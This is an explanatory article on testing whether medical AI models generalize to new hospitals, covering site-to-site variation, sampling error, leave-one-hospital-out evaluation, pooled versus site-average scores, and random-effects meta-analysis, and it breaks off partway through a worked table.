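# Site-by-Site Results and Average Scores in Tests of Whether Medical AI Generalizes to New Hospitals

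## Why a model's score differs from hospital to hospital

Medical prediction models take data about a patient, such as a chest X-ray, a tissue slide or a set of blood results, and return a diagnosis or the risk of some outcome. Developers usually train them on records from one or a few hospitals, and then other hospitals want to use them. A model generalizes to a new hospital if it performs about as well there as it did where it was developed. Models often fail to generalize, so researchers test them at several hospitals. Someone then has to decide whether to summarize the scores with an average, the lowest score, a range in which the next hospital's score should fall, or some other measure, and that choice can change the decision about the model.

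A *site* is a hospital or other place that supplies its own data. Machine learning papers call it a domain or an environment. Lasko, Strobl and Stead (2024), in *Why do probabilistic clinical models fail to transport between sites*, also count the same hospital a few years later as a new site. They argue that we should normally expect a model to perform worse at a new site, however careful its developers were.

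### What the scores measure

Accuracy is the share of patients the model classifies correctly. AUROC, which clinical statisticians call the c-statistic, is the chance that a random patient with the condition gets a higher score than a random patient without it. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is a perfect ranking. Calibration is how closely predicted risks match observed frequencies. In a well-calibrated model, about 10 of every 100 patients with a predicted risk of 10% have the condition.

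A model can keep its discrimination but lose its calibration. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of EuroSCORE, which predicts the risk of dying in hospital after heart surgery. In Great Britain and Ireland, actual mortality fell from 4.1% to 2.8% between 2001 and 2011, while the average predicted risk rose from 5.6% to 7.6%. The c-statistic (AUROC) showed no systematic decline. EuroSCORE therefore still ranked patients about as well as before, but by the end its average predicted risk was nearly three times the actual mortality. Calibration is typically more fragile than discrimination, both across places and over time, so a good AUROC at a new hospital doesn't show that the model's predicted risks are accurate there.

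A *deployment failure* is performance at a new site below a minimum fixed in advance. Setting that minimum takes clinical judgment about how much harm errors do. Van Calster and colleagues object to the habit of calling a model "validated" once its c-statistic passes 0.7 or 0.8, because such thresholds have no scientific basis. A hospital still needs a minimum below which it would refuse the model, and it should set that minimum before it sees the results.

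### What changes from one hospital to the next

Hospitals differ in their *case mix*, the mix of ages, illnesses and severity among their patients. Riley, Ensor and colleagues (2016) point out in *External validation of clinical prediction models using big datasets from e-health records* that case mix alone can change a model's performance, even when every predictor has the same effect on risk. AUROC is especially sensitive to how varied the patients are. If all of them are old and ill, the model gives them similar risks, which makes them hard to tell apart. One external test of 104 cardiovascular models, cited by Van Calster and colleagues, found a median c-statistic of 0.76 in the original data and 0.64 in new data. Adjusting for patient characteristics raised the second figure to 0.68, so about a third of the drop occurred because the new patients, who were clinical trial participants,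 were more alike.

Case mix can also make a model's task easier or harder in ways specific to the disease. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the second version of the Epic Sepsis Model, which predicts sepsis (organ failure caused by infection), at four US health systems. AUROC ranged from 0.82 at the University of Michigan to 0.92 at MetroHealth in Cleveland. One explanation they offer is that the model detects sepsis more easily in patients who arrive with it than in patients who develop it on the ward. At the two systems with lower scores, fewer than half of sepsis cases began in the emergency department, compared with 60% and 72% at the other two. However, each system had tuned the model on its own past patients, so the scores come from four related models rather than one fixed model.

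How common the disease is also affects a model's score, even when the model performs equally well on sick patients and equally well on healthy ones at each hospital. If a model correctly identifies 95% of sick patients and 80% of healthy ones, its accuracy is 81.5% where one patient in ten is sick and 87.5% where half are. A difference in prevalence alone does not change AUROC, but it does change calibration, because the model's predictions reflect the baseline risk at its training hospitals. Riley and colleagues give the example of the Wells score for blood clots in the leg. Among patients labeled low risk, 3% had a clot in the hospital outpatient clinics where the score was developed, compared with 12% in general practice, where doctors select suspected cases differently. Outcome rates commonly differ between hospitals. *Generalizability challenges of mortality risk prediction models* (Singh,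 Mhasawade and Chunara, 2022) examined intensive care records from 179 US hospitals, and death rates across the middle half of hospitals ranged from 3.9% to 9.3%.

Differences in equipment are another reason scores vary. Before a tissue slide reaches a model, laboratory staff freeze the tissue or fix it in formalin, stain it with two dyes and scan it, and each step leaves traces in the image. In *The impact of site-specific digital histology signatures on deep learning model accuracy* (2021), Howard, Dolezal and colleagues used a large public archive of tumor slides to train a network to identify the hospital that a slide came from. Its average AUROC was between 0.964 and 0.998 in all six cancers they tested. Standard methods for evening out the colors lowered the AUROC only modestly.

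A network that can recognize which hospital or scanner an image came from can use that as a clue to the diagnosis. Van Calster and colleagues describe a model for detecting hip fractures on X-rays that had a c-statistic of 0.78. When the researchers compared fracture patients with others of similar age, sex, weight and symptoms, the figure fell to 0.67. When they also matched on scanner and on how urgently the doctor had ordered the image, it fell to 0.52, close to the 0.5 expected from chance. The link between scanner type and fractures depends on how a hospital organizes its work, so it may not hold at another hospital.

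The effect of stains and scanners varies a lot. Chai, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of tissue staining and scanner variation on the performance*, trained classifiers for 14 types of soft tissue tumor on slides stained at a single London hospital. They built most of these on pathology foundation models, which are large networks pretrained on huge collections of slides. On slides from dozens of other hospitals, even the best models lost 6–10% in accuracy. Those slides also came from other patients, so staining may not explain the whole drop. Their scanner experiment avoided this problem by using the same slides, which they scanned on three machines, training a separate classifier on each set of scans. Four of the seven models did noticeably worse when the training and test scans came from different makes of machine, while two did about as well. *Current Pathology Foundation Models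 are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (2025) also reports wide differences in robustness among ten pathology foundation models.

Radiology results are similarly uneven. *The Impact of Scanner Domain Shift on Deep Learning Performance* (2024) covers fourteen combinations of dataset, task and scanner change. Performance fell in eleven of them, most severely for MRI, moderately for X-ray and very little for CT. For some tasks, the scanner hardly matters. In *Generalisation of automatic tumour segmentation in histopathological whole-slide images*, a model's tumor outlines overlapped with the reference outlines by an average of between 82.9% and 84.6% on each of the five scanners tested. However, a stable AUROC doesn't rule out a scanner effect. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) cites a study of identical slides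 on different scanners in which AUROC stayed largely the same but calibration shifted.

Differences in how hospitals order tests and record care can also change a model's score. Doctors order a test because they suspect something, so the fact that a result exists is informative, but how much suspicion prompts a test varies between hospitals. Lasko and colleagues also note that two hospitals may file the same laboratory test under different codes. *Characterizing the limitations of using diagnosis codes* compares two children's hospitals with similar patients and finds large differences in how often staff entered the relevant diagnosis codes. The hospitals also differed in which tests they ordered and what their laboratories counted as a normal result. The definition of the disease can change a score too. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, one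 model had an AUROC of 0.94, 0.89 or 0.85, depending on which of three definitions of sepsis the researchers used. That range is almost as wide as the one across the four health systems that Wong and colleagues tested.

*Cross-Site Predictions of Readmission After Psychiatric Hospitalization With Mood or Psychotic Disorders* found that a model's performance and the predictors it relied on varied substantially even among four hospitals in one area that belong to one health system and share databases. Researchers usually cannot say which cause lowered a model's score. When a model of long hospital stays lost accuracy at a second hospital, *Prolonged Length of Stay After Lung Resection* listed differences in the operations, the surgical approach and the processing of blood pressure data as possible causes, but could not determine how much each contributed. Measuring how different two hospitals'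 data are helps only slightly, because Singh and colleagues found a low correlation between that difference and the performance a model lost.

### Sampling error

Everything so far concerns true performance, the score a model would get if it were tested on an unlimited supply of a hospital's patients. No test can measure this exactly, since each uses a finite number of patients. A different few hundred from the same wards would have given a slightly different score. Because of this *sampling error*, observed scores would differ between hospitals even if true performance were identical at all of them.

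The standard error gives the typical size of the sampling error in a model's accuracy. If a model classifies a proportion *p* of *n* patients correctly, the standard error is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), and the true accuracy will usually lie within about two standard errors of the observed accuracy. Testing four times as many patients halves the standard error.

Consider an invented model that its developers trained once and never altered. Eight hospitals have tested it, and the minimum acceptable accuracy is 0.80.

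| Hospital | Patients | Accuracy | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4,000 | 0.92 | 0.004 |
| B | 2,000 | 0.90 | 0.007 |
| C | 1,000 | 0.91 | 0.009 |
| D | 1,000 | 0.88 | 0.010 |
| E | 500 | 0.86 | 0.016 |
| F | 500 | 0.89 | 0.014 |
| G | 500 | 0.84 | 0.016 |
| H | 500 | 0.74 | 0.020 |

Some of these differences could be due to chance. B and C differ by one point, which is about how much scores would differ by chance if the model were equally accurate at both hospitals. The three-point difference between E and F could also be due to chance.

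At Hospital H, however, the model really does fail. Its accuracy is 0.06 below the minimum, which is three times the standard error of about 0.02. Two standard errors either side of 0.74 gives a range of roughly 0.70 to 0.78, all below the minimum. A model with a true accuracy of exactly 0.80 would get about 400 of 500 patients right, and the chance of its getting 370 or fewer, as happened at H, is below one in a thousand. The chance that at least one of eight such hospitals would do this badly by luck is still under 1%, so H's result is unlikely to be explained by its being the lowest of eight.

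With 50 patients instead of 500, the same 0.74 would have had a standard error of 0.06, too large to support a conclusion. The precision of AUROC and calibration estimates depends mostly on the number of patients in the rarer group, usually those with the disease. A hospital that tests a model on 500 patients, 5% of whom have the condition, has only 25 cases. Van Calster and colleagues quote rules of thumb that set the minimum at 100 to 200 such patients. In a review of 78 external tests cited by Riley and colleagues, 46% had fewer than 100.

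Riley and colleagues plotted the c-statistic of QRISK2, a British score for the risk of heart disease and stroke, at 364 general practices against the number of cardiovascular events at each. The results vary because of both chance and real differences between practices. The points form a funnel, with small practices scattered widely and large ones closer together. The researchers drew a band in which 95% of practices should fall given their sampling error. They suggest looking into the practices below it, but warn that about one in twenty will land outside the band by chance.

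### Three questions about one table

A reader may want to use the eight-hospital table to compare two algorithms, judge how well this model does overall, or predict how it will do at the next hospital. A single number can't serve all three purposes, though people often use one that way.

To choose between algorithms, one needs to compare their scores at the same hospitals, so that a difficult hospital is difficult for both. The better algorithm may still be unusable at Hospital H. A model's overall score depends on how the results are averaged. Hospital A supplied 4,000 of the 10,000 patients, so it heavily influences a score over all patients, whereas an average over hospitals gives Hospital H as much weight as Hospital A. A ninth hospital deciding whether to buy the model needs to know how likely it is to get results like Hospital H's. That depends on how widely true performance varies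 between hospitals and on whether the ninth hospital resembles the eight that ran the test.

Clinical statistics and machine learning approached these questions differently. Lasko and colleagues trace the concern in medicine to 1961, when Homer Warner built the first probabilistic model of symptoms and disease, which then failed on data from elsewhere. Statisticians later borrowed methods from meta-analysis, which combines the results of separate clinical trials. Riley and colleagues treat each practice or hospital as a separate external test and estimate how much true performance varies between them, expressed as tau-squared and a prediction interval. Machine learning researchers mostly wanted to know which training method copes best with change. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2021) assembled ten datasets for this purpose, including one of tissue slides from five hospitals, with a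 public leaderboard. It distinguishes *domain generalization*, where the test sites are absent from training and the usual aim is a low average error, from *subpopulation shift*, where the test groups were all present in training but in different proportions and the usual aim is a low error on the worst group. It includes only datasets where the change of site or group clearly hurt performance. This suits comparisons of methods, since a dataset without a drop leaves nothing to improve, but it makes the benchmark a poor guide to how often a model will fail at a new hospital.

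## How test hospitals are held out and their scores averaged

The choice of which patients train the model and which test it determines what the hospital scores estimate. Averaging can then hide a failure at one hospital and, with AUROC, can even give a score higher than the model reaches at any hospital included in the average.

### Splitting the data

Suppose eight hospitals share their records with a team developing a model. In a random patient split, the team mixes all the patients together, trains on most of them and tests on the rest. Teams usually repeat this by *K-fold cross-validation*, in which they divide the patients into K equal groups and test on each group in turn after training on the others. Every hospital supplies both training and test patients, so the average of the K scores estimates how well the model will do on new patients at the same eight hospitals. Those hospitals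 need this estimate if they plan to use the model themselves, but it is much less useful to a ninth, because no test patient came from an unfamiliar scanner, laboratory or record system.

With a fixed held-out hospital, the team trains the model on data from seven hospitals and tests it on patients from the eighth. The score is a fair estimate of performance at that hospital because none of its data was used in training. But this tests only one hospital, and the result may depend heavily on which one the team picked.

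In leave-one-hospital-out evaluation, each hospital is the test site once. With eight hospitals, A to H, the team trains a model on B to H and tests it on A, then trains a new model from scratch on A and C to H and tests it on B, and so on. The average of the eight scores estimates how well a model trained this way on seven hospitals would do at another hospital of the same kind.

Every design also needs patients set aside for tuning, because the team chooses settings such as the learning rate, and decides when to stop training, by checking the model on data outside the training set. If the team checks on the held-out hospital, it will tend to pick the version that happens to suit that hospital, and the score will be too high. The strict remedy is to hold out a second hospital for tuning within each round, which multiplies the number of models to train.

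### How far the estimates miss

Leinonen, Wong and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical investigation of multi-source cross-validation in clinical ECG classification*, measured how far off random splits and leave-one-hospital-out evaluation are in estimating a model's performance in a new place. They combined 103,438 electrocardiograms (ECGs, recordings of the heart's electrical activity) from five public sources, three Chinese, one American and one mainly German. The models had to recognize 16 abnormalities and the normal rhythm. One source contains recordings from 11 unnamed hospitals and another from two, so the researchers call their version of leave-one-hospital-out evaluation *leave-source-out*.

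They set one source aside as the new hospital. They used the other four to estimate performance twice, once by 4-fold cross-validation with all the recordings mixed and once by leaving out each of the four sources in turn. Then they trained a final model on all four, tested it on the fifth source, and subtracted its AUROC from each estimate to get the error. A positive error means the estimate was too optimistic. They repeated this with each source as the new hospital and with four kinds of model. The table gives the errors for AUROC averaged over the diagnoses.

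| Model | Mean error, 4-fold | Mean error, leave-source-out | SD of errors, 4-fold | SD of errors, leave-source-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Residual network | +0.112 | −0.006 | 0.113 | 0.137 |
| Transformer | +0.040 | −0.030 | 0.026 | 0.034 |
| Logistic regression | +0.047 | +0.001 | 0.041 | 0.045 |
| XGBoost (decision trees) | +0.068 | +0.004 | 0.033 | 0.026 |

Random splitting overestimated performance for all four models. The overestimates were larger, from 0.06 to 0.18, on a second AUROC that lumps the diagnoses together. Leave-source-out had a mean error of 0.03 or less in every case. Its errors varied more than those of random splitting in seven of the eight comparisons, but its total error, which combines bias and variability, was lower in all eight.

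The near-zero bias follows partly from the design. Over the five repetitions, every source serves both as the new hospital and as a left-out source in the estimates for the others. Easy and difficult sources therefore cancel out of the mean error, leaving the difference between training on three sources and training on four. The near-zero bias shows that losing one more source barely affected these models' average performance, but the estimate for any particular source could still be far off. For the residual network, the errors had a standard deviation of 0.137, so a hospital that expected an AUROC of 0.85 could easily have got 0.71.

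The rotation also helps explain why leave-source-out errors vary more. When the new source is difficult, the estimate comes from the four easier sources and is too high. When the new source is easy, the estimate is too low. The 4-fold estimate hardly changed with the choice of source.

Leinonen and colleagues also tested the common case in which developers have data from only one source. They ran 5-fold cross-validation within one source and then tested the model on each of the other four. Of the 40 mean errors they report, 39 were positive, meaning that cross-validation overestimated the score at the new source on average, and the largest was 0.24. In some individual tests, however, the model did better at the new source than cross-validation had predicted.

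These figures warrant caution. Over 70% of the recordings came from China. One source used a different coding scheme and did not record whether abnormal ECGs had a normal underlying rhythm, so the researchers filled in that label with a statistical model. Some of the apparent failures may therefore be disagreements about labels, although a new hospital would also have its own coding habits. The sources clearly differed, since a network that the researchers trained to identify an ECG's source was right 97% of the time, compared with 42% for always guessing the largest source.

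### The models tested and the model deployed

Leave-one-hospital-out evaluation does not test the model that hospitals will eventually receive. After the eight rounds, the team normally trains that model on data from all eight hospitals to avoid wasting any, which leaves no unseen hospital to test it on. The eight scores come from eight other models, each trained without one of the hospitals, so strictly speaking they measure the training method.

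The final model is trained on more hospitals than any of the tested models, so it will probably do slightly better than the estimate. The transformer's mean error of −0.030 fits this. With only two or three hospitals, the estimate could be far too pessimistic, because leaving one out removes much of the variety in the training data. Leinonen and colleagues argue that for clinical models it is better to underestimate performance than to overestimate it.

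When hospitals differ in size, leave-one-hospital-out evaluation trains the models on different numbers of patients. If the invented eight-hospital table had come from this method, the model tested at A would have been trained on 6,000 patients and the model tested at H on 9,500. A low score at A might then mean that the hospital is unusual or that the model had less training data. The models also share most of their training data, so their scores aren't independent, which makes it hard to compute a trustworthy confidence interval.

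The invented table avoids these problems because all eight hospitals tested the same finished model. A buyer should prefer that kind of evidence. Leave-one-hospital-out evaluation is more useful earlier, when a team is choosing a training method and doesn't yet have a product.

### One test hospital: Camelyon17-WILDS

Camelyon17-WILDS, the tissue-slide dataset in the WILDS collection, shows how little we can learn from a single test hospital. It contains 455,954 small square patches cut from 50 slides of lymph nodes, ten from each of five Dutch hospitals. A model has to decide whether the center of each patch contains breast cancer that has spread. Half the patches in each part of the dataset are positive, so guessing gives 50% accuracy. Three hospitals are used for training, a fourth for tuning and the fifth for testing. Koh and colleagues chose the test hospital because its patches looked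 the most different from the rest.

The 2021 baseline, a standard image network trained from scratch, averaged 93.2% on held-out patches from the training hospitals, 84.9% at the tuning hospital and 70.3% at the test hospital. The first figure is inflated because the held-out patches came from the same 30 slides as the training patches. The second is probably a little high too, because the researchers stopped training when accuracy at the tuning hospital peaked.

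The test result usually appears as 70.3% with a standard deviation of 6.4. The 6.4 measures how much the result at the one test hospital differed across ten training runs, not how much results vary between hospitals. The runs used the same data and settings and differed only in the random numbers that set the network's starting weights and the order of the patches. The tuning hospital's 84.9% is more than two of these standard deviations above 70.3%. A hundred more runs would give a very precise average for the test hospital but wouldn't show how the network would perform at a sixth hospital.

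The number of patches is misleading for a similar reason. The test hospital supplied 85,054 patches, but they come from ten slides, and patches from one slide share the same stain, the same scan and often the same tumor. The real uncertainty is therefore much larger than the standard error of about 0.2 percentage points given by the formula in the previous section, which assumes independent patients.

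The choice of test hospital can even change which algorithm looks best. Koh and colleagues also tried CORAL, a method that trains the network to represent images from different hospitals similarly. At the tuning hospital, CORAL scored 86.2%, slightly above the baseline's 84.9%. At the test hospital, it scored 59.5%, almost 11 points below the baseline. The researchers warn that testing at a single other hospital might be insufficient.

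When the researchers moved one of the test hospital's ten slides into the training set, accuracy on the other nine rose from 71.0% to 82.9%. Much of the failure therefore came from training without any slides from that hospital, not only from the difficulty of its slides. This suggests that a hospital with a few labeled slides of its own might get much better results than the headline score, although results varied even more across the ten runs than before the move.

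The 70.3% comes from a deliberately plain method, and models can score higher. Koh and colleagues cite earlier work in which varying the colors of the training images closed the gap on a variant of the dataset. They therefore set up one leaderboard track for general methods trained from scratch and another that allows color techniques and pretrained networks. *Transfer Calibrated Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) reports a similar drop with the plain method. The same type of network, retrained from scratch, reached 96.6% on new patches from the training hospitals but only 78.7% and 67.3% at the two held-out hospitals, neither of which was used for tuning.

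Some newer work starts from pathology foundation models instead. In *Scalable Bayesian Gaussian Process Classification for Cancer Histopathology*, Zheng, Chan and colleagues (2026) gave their classifier features from Phikon, a network pretrained on about 40 million tissue images. At the test hospital, their method cut calibration error by up to 88% and the rate of missed tumors by up to 90%, relative to the alternatives they tried. They note that the pretraining means this isn't a standard leaderboard entry. They repeated their main experiments five times and report the spread over those runs, again for one hospital. *Evidence Field for Histopathology* (2026) doesn't use foundation models. It reserves two hospitals for evaluation and keeps training and test patients separate within the other three, which avoids the inflated in-hospital score of the original benchmark.

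Researchers can also divide the five hospitals by scanner. According to *Detecting Performance Degradation under Data Shift in Pathology Vision-Language Model* (2026), three of them use the same type of scanner and the other two each use a different type. That paper treats the three as familiar and the other two as new. Holding out one of the three would probably be an easier test, since the model would already have been trained on images from that type of scanner.

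### Pooled and site-average scores

Once a model has scores from several hospitals, the two obvious ways to combine them are the pooled score and the site-average score. If hospital *i* tested the model on *nᵢ* patients and found an accuracy of *aᵢ*, and there are *k* hospitals, then

pooled score = Σ*nᵢaᵢ* / Σ*nᵢ*

site-average score = Σ*aᵢ* / *k*

In the invented table, the model classified 8,935 of 10,000 patients correctly, a pooled score of 0.894. The eight hospitals' accuracies add up to 6.94, which gives a site average of 0.868. The pooled score is higher because the largest hospital also had the highest accuracy.

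The pooled score is the chance that the model is right about a patient picked at random from all 10,000, so it suits a health system estimating how many of its patients will get a wrong answer. The site average is the expected accuracy at a hospital picked at random from the eight, so it is more useful to a ninth hospital. Its sampling error is larger, about 0.005 compared with 0.003, because small hospitals with imprecise results count as much as large ones.

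Both figures are well above the minimum of 0.80, and neither shows how the model did at Hospital H. If its accuracy at H had been 0.50, no better than a coin toss, the pooled score would still have been 0.882 and the site average 0.838. With the other seven hospitals unchanged, accuracy at H would have to fall to 0.20 before the site average reached the minimum.

Even a team that holds hospitals out properly can pool their data afterwards. *Transfer Calibrated Prediction Powered Inference* merges the two held-out Camelyon17 hospitals into one target population and notes that the result is a mixture. One of the two supplies 71% of the patches, so the combined accuracy mostly reflects accuracy at that hospital.

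### Why a pooled AUROC can exceed every hospital's own score

Pooled accuracy always falls between the lowest and highest hospital accuracy. Pooled AUROC can fall outside the range of the hospitals' AUROCs because it also compares patients from different hospitals. The best-known example is *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (2018), in which Zech, Badgeley and colleagues collected 158,323 chest X-rays from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center, Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana. They trained models on the NIH images, on the Mount Sinai images and on both, and tested all three on new patients.

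| Trained on | AUROC at NIH | AUROC at Mount Sinai | AUROC, NIH and Mount Sinai pooled | AUROC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

In every row, the pooled AUROC is higher than the AUROC at either hospital. For example, the network trained on data from both hospitals has a pooled AUROC of 0.931, but only 0.805 at one hospital and 0.733 at the other.

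The explanation is that pneumonia was far more common at Mount Sinai, where 34.2% of the X-rays had a pneumonia label, than at NIH, where 1.2% did. About 91% of the pneumonia images in the two collections came from Mount Sinai, and about 80% of the other images came from NIH. AUROC compares pairs of images, one with pneumonia and one without, and in roughly 73% of these pairs the pneumonia image is from Mount Sinai and the other is from NIH. A program that ignores the lungs and gives every Mount Sinai image the higher score gets all of those pairs right. It gets half credit for the 25% of pairs in which both images come from the same hospital, and it gets the remaining 2% wrong. Its AUROC is therefore about 0.86. Zech and colleagues got 0.861 when they sorted their test images by hospital alone.

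A network can easily learn to recognize which hospital an image came from. The researchers trained one to do this, and it identified the hospital correctly for more than 99.9% of the NIH and Mount Sinai images. One clue was a metal marker that technicians place in the corner of the image to show left and right, but most regions of an image were enough on their own to identify the hospital.

To check that the difference in pneumonia rates was responsible, they drew sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, and varied how the pneumonia cases were divided between the hospitals while keeping the overall rate at 5%. When both hospitals had a rate of 5%, the pooled AUROC was 0.739 and the AUROC in Indiana was 0.732. When Mount Sinai had a rate of 9.9% and NIH 0.1%, the pooled AUROC rose to 0.899, while the AUROC in Indiana was 0.641. Making the hospital a better clue to the diagnosis therefore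 raised the pooled score by 0.16 without any benefit at a new hospital. It is less clear that it lowered the score there, because the Indiana data included only 39 pneumonia cases and the two confidence intervals overlap.

The jointly trained network scored 0.815 in Indiana, slightly better than at Mount Sinai and clearly better than at NIH, although the small number of cases leaves a wide confidence interval of 0.745 to 0.885. Its average across those two training hospitals, scored separately, is 0.769, so by that standard it didn't get worse in Indiana. People often cite this study for the fall from 0.931 at the training hospitals to 0.815 in Indiana, but most or all of that apparent drop comes from comparing a pooled score with a single-site score.

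The study's evidence of poor generalization is in the other rows. At Mount Sinai, the network trained there scored 0.802 and the one trained at NIH scored 0.695. At NIH, the network trained there scored 0.750 and the one trained at Mount Sinai scored 0.717. Each comparison uses the same test patients and changes only the source of the training data, so an easier or harder group of patients can't explain the difference. Koh and colleagues recommend this kind of comparison for measuring the effect of a change of hospital when there are enough data.

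It is better to compute AUROC separately at each hospital and then average the results. This removes comparisons between patients at different hospitals, though a model may still use shortcuts within a single hospital. Among the portable X-rays at Mount Sinai, a network could distinguish images taken on the wards from those taken in the emergency department without error, and pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1% compared with 32.8%). The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers.

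### DomainBed: averages of averages

Machine learning benchmarks often average scores several times over. An influential example is DomainBed, which *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) introduced to compare methods for domain generalization. Its first version has seven image datasets, none of them medical. Each dataset contains several domains, such as photographs, cartoons and sketches of the same kinds of object. These domains correspond to the hospitals in a medical test.

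For each dataset, the protocol holds out one domain and trains 20 models on the others, each with a random combination of settings. A rule fixed beforehand picks one of the 20 models, and that model's accuracy on the held-out domain becomes the score for that domain. The protocol repeats this for every domain and averages the scores. It runs the whole procedure three times with new random choices and averages again, then averages over the seven datasets to get one number for each training method. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz trained 45,900 networks this way.

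Averaging over the held-out domains hides the differences between them. On VLCS, a dataset made up of four photo collections, ordinary training had an average accuracy of 77.4%, with scores of 97.6%, 76.4%, 72.2% and 63.3% on the individual collections. The best method in earlier literature had a lower average, 75.9%, but scored 67.6% on the hardest collection, more than four points above ordinary training. If the collections were hospitals, the method with the better average would have been the worse choice for the hospital where errors were most likely.

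Averaging over the three repetitions reduces the effect of chance in training and tuning. The protocol also reports a standard error, which was 0.3 points for the VLCS average. As with Camelyon17-WILDS, this standard error measures variation between repeated runs, not differences between the four collections, whose scores were as much as 34 points apart.

The average over datasets loses the most, because a large difference on one dataset can outweigh small differences on all the others. One set of results compares ordinary training with *invariant risk minimization*, a method that looks for features whose relation to the answer is the same in every training domain. The newer method has the higher overall average, 69.2% against 68.9%. Yet ordinary training did better on five of the seven datasets. The newer method owes its lead to a single artificial dataset of colored handwritten digits,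 where it was almost 12 points ahead. Without the digits, ordinary training would lead by nearly two points. (These results come from a version of the protocol that tunes each method on the test domain, which Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz include for reference and do not consider a valid benchmark.)

The same colored digits distort a comparison of tuning rules. Ordinary training averaged 67.0% when the researchers tuned it on spare data from the training domains, and 63.8% when they tuned it by leaving out one training domain at a time. About four-fifths of that gap comes from the digits, so the averages don't show that hospitals should avoid the second rule. Koh and colleagues also found that tuning on an unseen domain worked as well or better on their WILDS datasets. They suggest this may be partly because those datasets tend to have many more domains.

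Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz publish the score for every domain in an appendix, but readers who compare methods only by the final column will not see those scores.

### The case for averages

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz describe leave-one-domain-out tuning as assuming that the training and test domains are all drawn from one larger population of domains, and as aiming for the best average performance over that population. If that is the aim, the plain mean of the held-out scores is the natural estimate of success. A researcher developing a training method for others to use in many different places could reasonably adopt this aim.

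Averages are also stable. Removing any one hospital from the invented table would leave the site average between 0.860 and 0.886, but removing H would raise the lowest score from 0.74 to 0.84. Chance errors at different hospitals partly cancel, so the site average has a sampling error of only 0.005, compared with 0.020 for H alone. In DomainBed, most of the standard errors for a single dataset are below one point. That precision allowed Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz to report that none of the eight specialized methods they tested beat the average of ordinary training by more than one point.

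Averages work especially well for comparing two models on the same hospitals, because the difference between the models' site averages equals the average of their differences at each hospital. If one model were two points more accurate than the other at all eight hospitals, its site average would be exactly two points higher, however much the hospitals varied. The difference between the models' lowest scores need not equal the average difference, since those scores may come from different hospitals.

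This defence is weak because an average lets a gain at one hospital offset a loss at another. If an algorithm gains ten points at Hospital A and loses ten at Hospital H, its site average stays the same. A researcher ranking algorithms may accept this, but patients at Hospital H don't benefit from the improvement at Hospital A.

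## How clinical statistics measures the spread between hospitals

Along with the average, clinical statisticians report tau-squared, which measures the spread between hospitals, and a prediction interval for the next hospital. Both come from the meta-analysis of clinical trials. In *A re-evaluation of random-effects meta-analysis*, Higgins, Thompson and Spiegelhalter (2009) complained that analysts often left out the key results because they estimated the mean effect and neglected the rest of the distribution. The paper proposed a simple prediction interval, which researchers now also use for prediction models.

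### The random-effects model

Suppose *k* hospitals have tested the same prediction model. Hospital *i* observed a score of *yᵢ*, and the model's true score there is *θᵢ*. The random-effects model consists of two lines:

*yᵢ* ~ Normal(*θᵢ*, *sᵢ*²)

*θᵢ* ~ Normal(*μ*, *τ*²)

The line for *yᵢ* describes sampling error, with variance *sᵢ*², the square of the hospital's standard error. The line for *θᵢ* describes real differences between hospitals, whose true scores follow a bell curve with mean *μ* and variance *τ*² (tau-squared). Testing more patients at each hospital makes the estimate of tau-squared more precise but doesn't shrink tau-squared itself. If tau-squared were zero, the model would perform equally well at every hospital, and chance would explain every difference in the table.

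The line for *θᵢ* also treats the tested hospitals as draws from a larger population that includes the next hospital. This assumption, called exchangeability, can fail in practice.

Analysts have to infer tau-squared from the observed scores. Real differences and sampling error both spread those scores out, and their variances add. The simplest estimate of tau-squared, called a moment estimate, is therefore the variance of the observed scores minus the average sampling variance. Published analyses more often use restricted maximum likelihood, which finds the value of tau-squared that best fits the data, but it also works by separating real differences from sampling error.

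### Why analysts use the logit scale

A bell curve extends equally far in both directions, but accuracy and AUROC can't exceed 1. If a model's average accuracy is 0.90, no hospital can be more than 0.10 above the average, while a bad one can be much further below it. Analysts therefore usually convert the scores to logits first:

logit(*p*) = ln(*p* / (1 − *p*))

On the log-odds scale, an accuracy of 0.50 becomes 0, 0.80 becomes 1.39, 0.90 becomes 2.20 and 0.99 becomes 4.60. The scale has no upper limit, and it stretches differences between accuracies near 1, so going from 0.90 to 0.95 is about as large a step as going from 0.80 to 0.89.

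Snell, Ensor and colleagues (2017), in *Meta-analysis of prediction model performance across multiple studies*, used simulation to find out which scale suits each performance measure. For each of 63 combinations of outcome rate, predictor strength and variation between populations, they created 1,000 test populations of 500,000 patients each. Populations this large have almost no sampling error, so the scores showed the true variation between them. When predictor strength varied between populations, the distribution of AUROC was often skewed, especially when its average was about 0.9. The logit scale removed much of the skew, but not all of it when predictor strength varied a lot.

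The choice of scale hardly affects the average but can noticeably change the prediction interval. Snell and colleagues calculated a prediction interval for QRISK2, the British cardiovascular risk score, from 25 general practices. The interval ran from 0.69 to 0.97 on the raw AUROC scale and from 0.67 to 0.92 on the logit scale. They also cite an earlier analysis in which the raw scale fitted better, so the logit scale is a sensible default but won't suit every dataset.

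### Tau-squared in the eight-hospital example

Here are the eight invented hospitals on the logit scale. The sampling variance of the logit of an accuracy *p* is approximately 1/(*np*(1 − *p*)), where *n* is the number of patients.

| Hospital | Patients | Accuracy | Logit | Sampling variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4,000 | 0.92 | 2.442 | 0.003 |
| B | 2,000 | 0.90 | 2.197 | 0.006 |
| C | 1,000 | 0.91 | 2.314 | 0.012 |
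| D | 1,000 | 0.88 | 1.992 | 0.009 |
| E | 500 | 0.86 | 1.815 | 0.017 |
| F | 500 | 0.89 | 2.091 | 0.020 |
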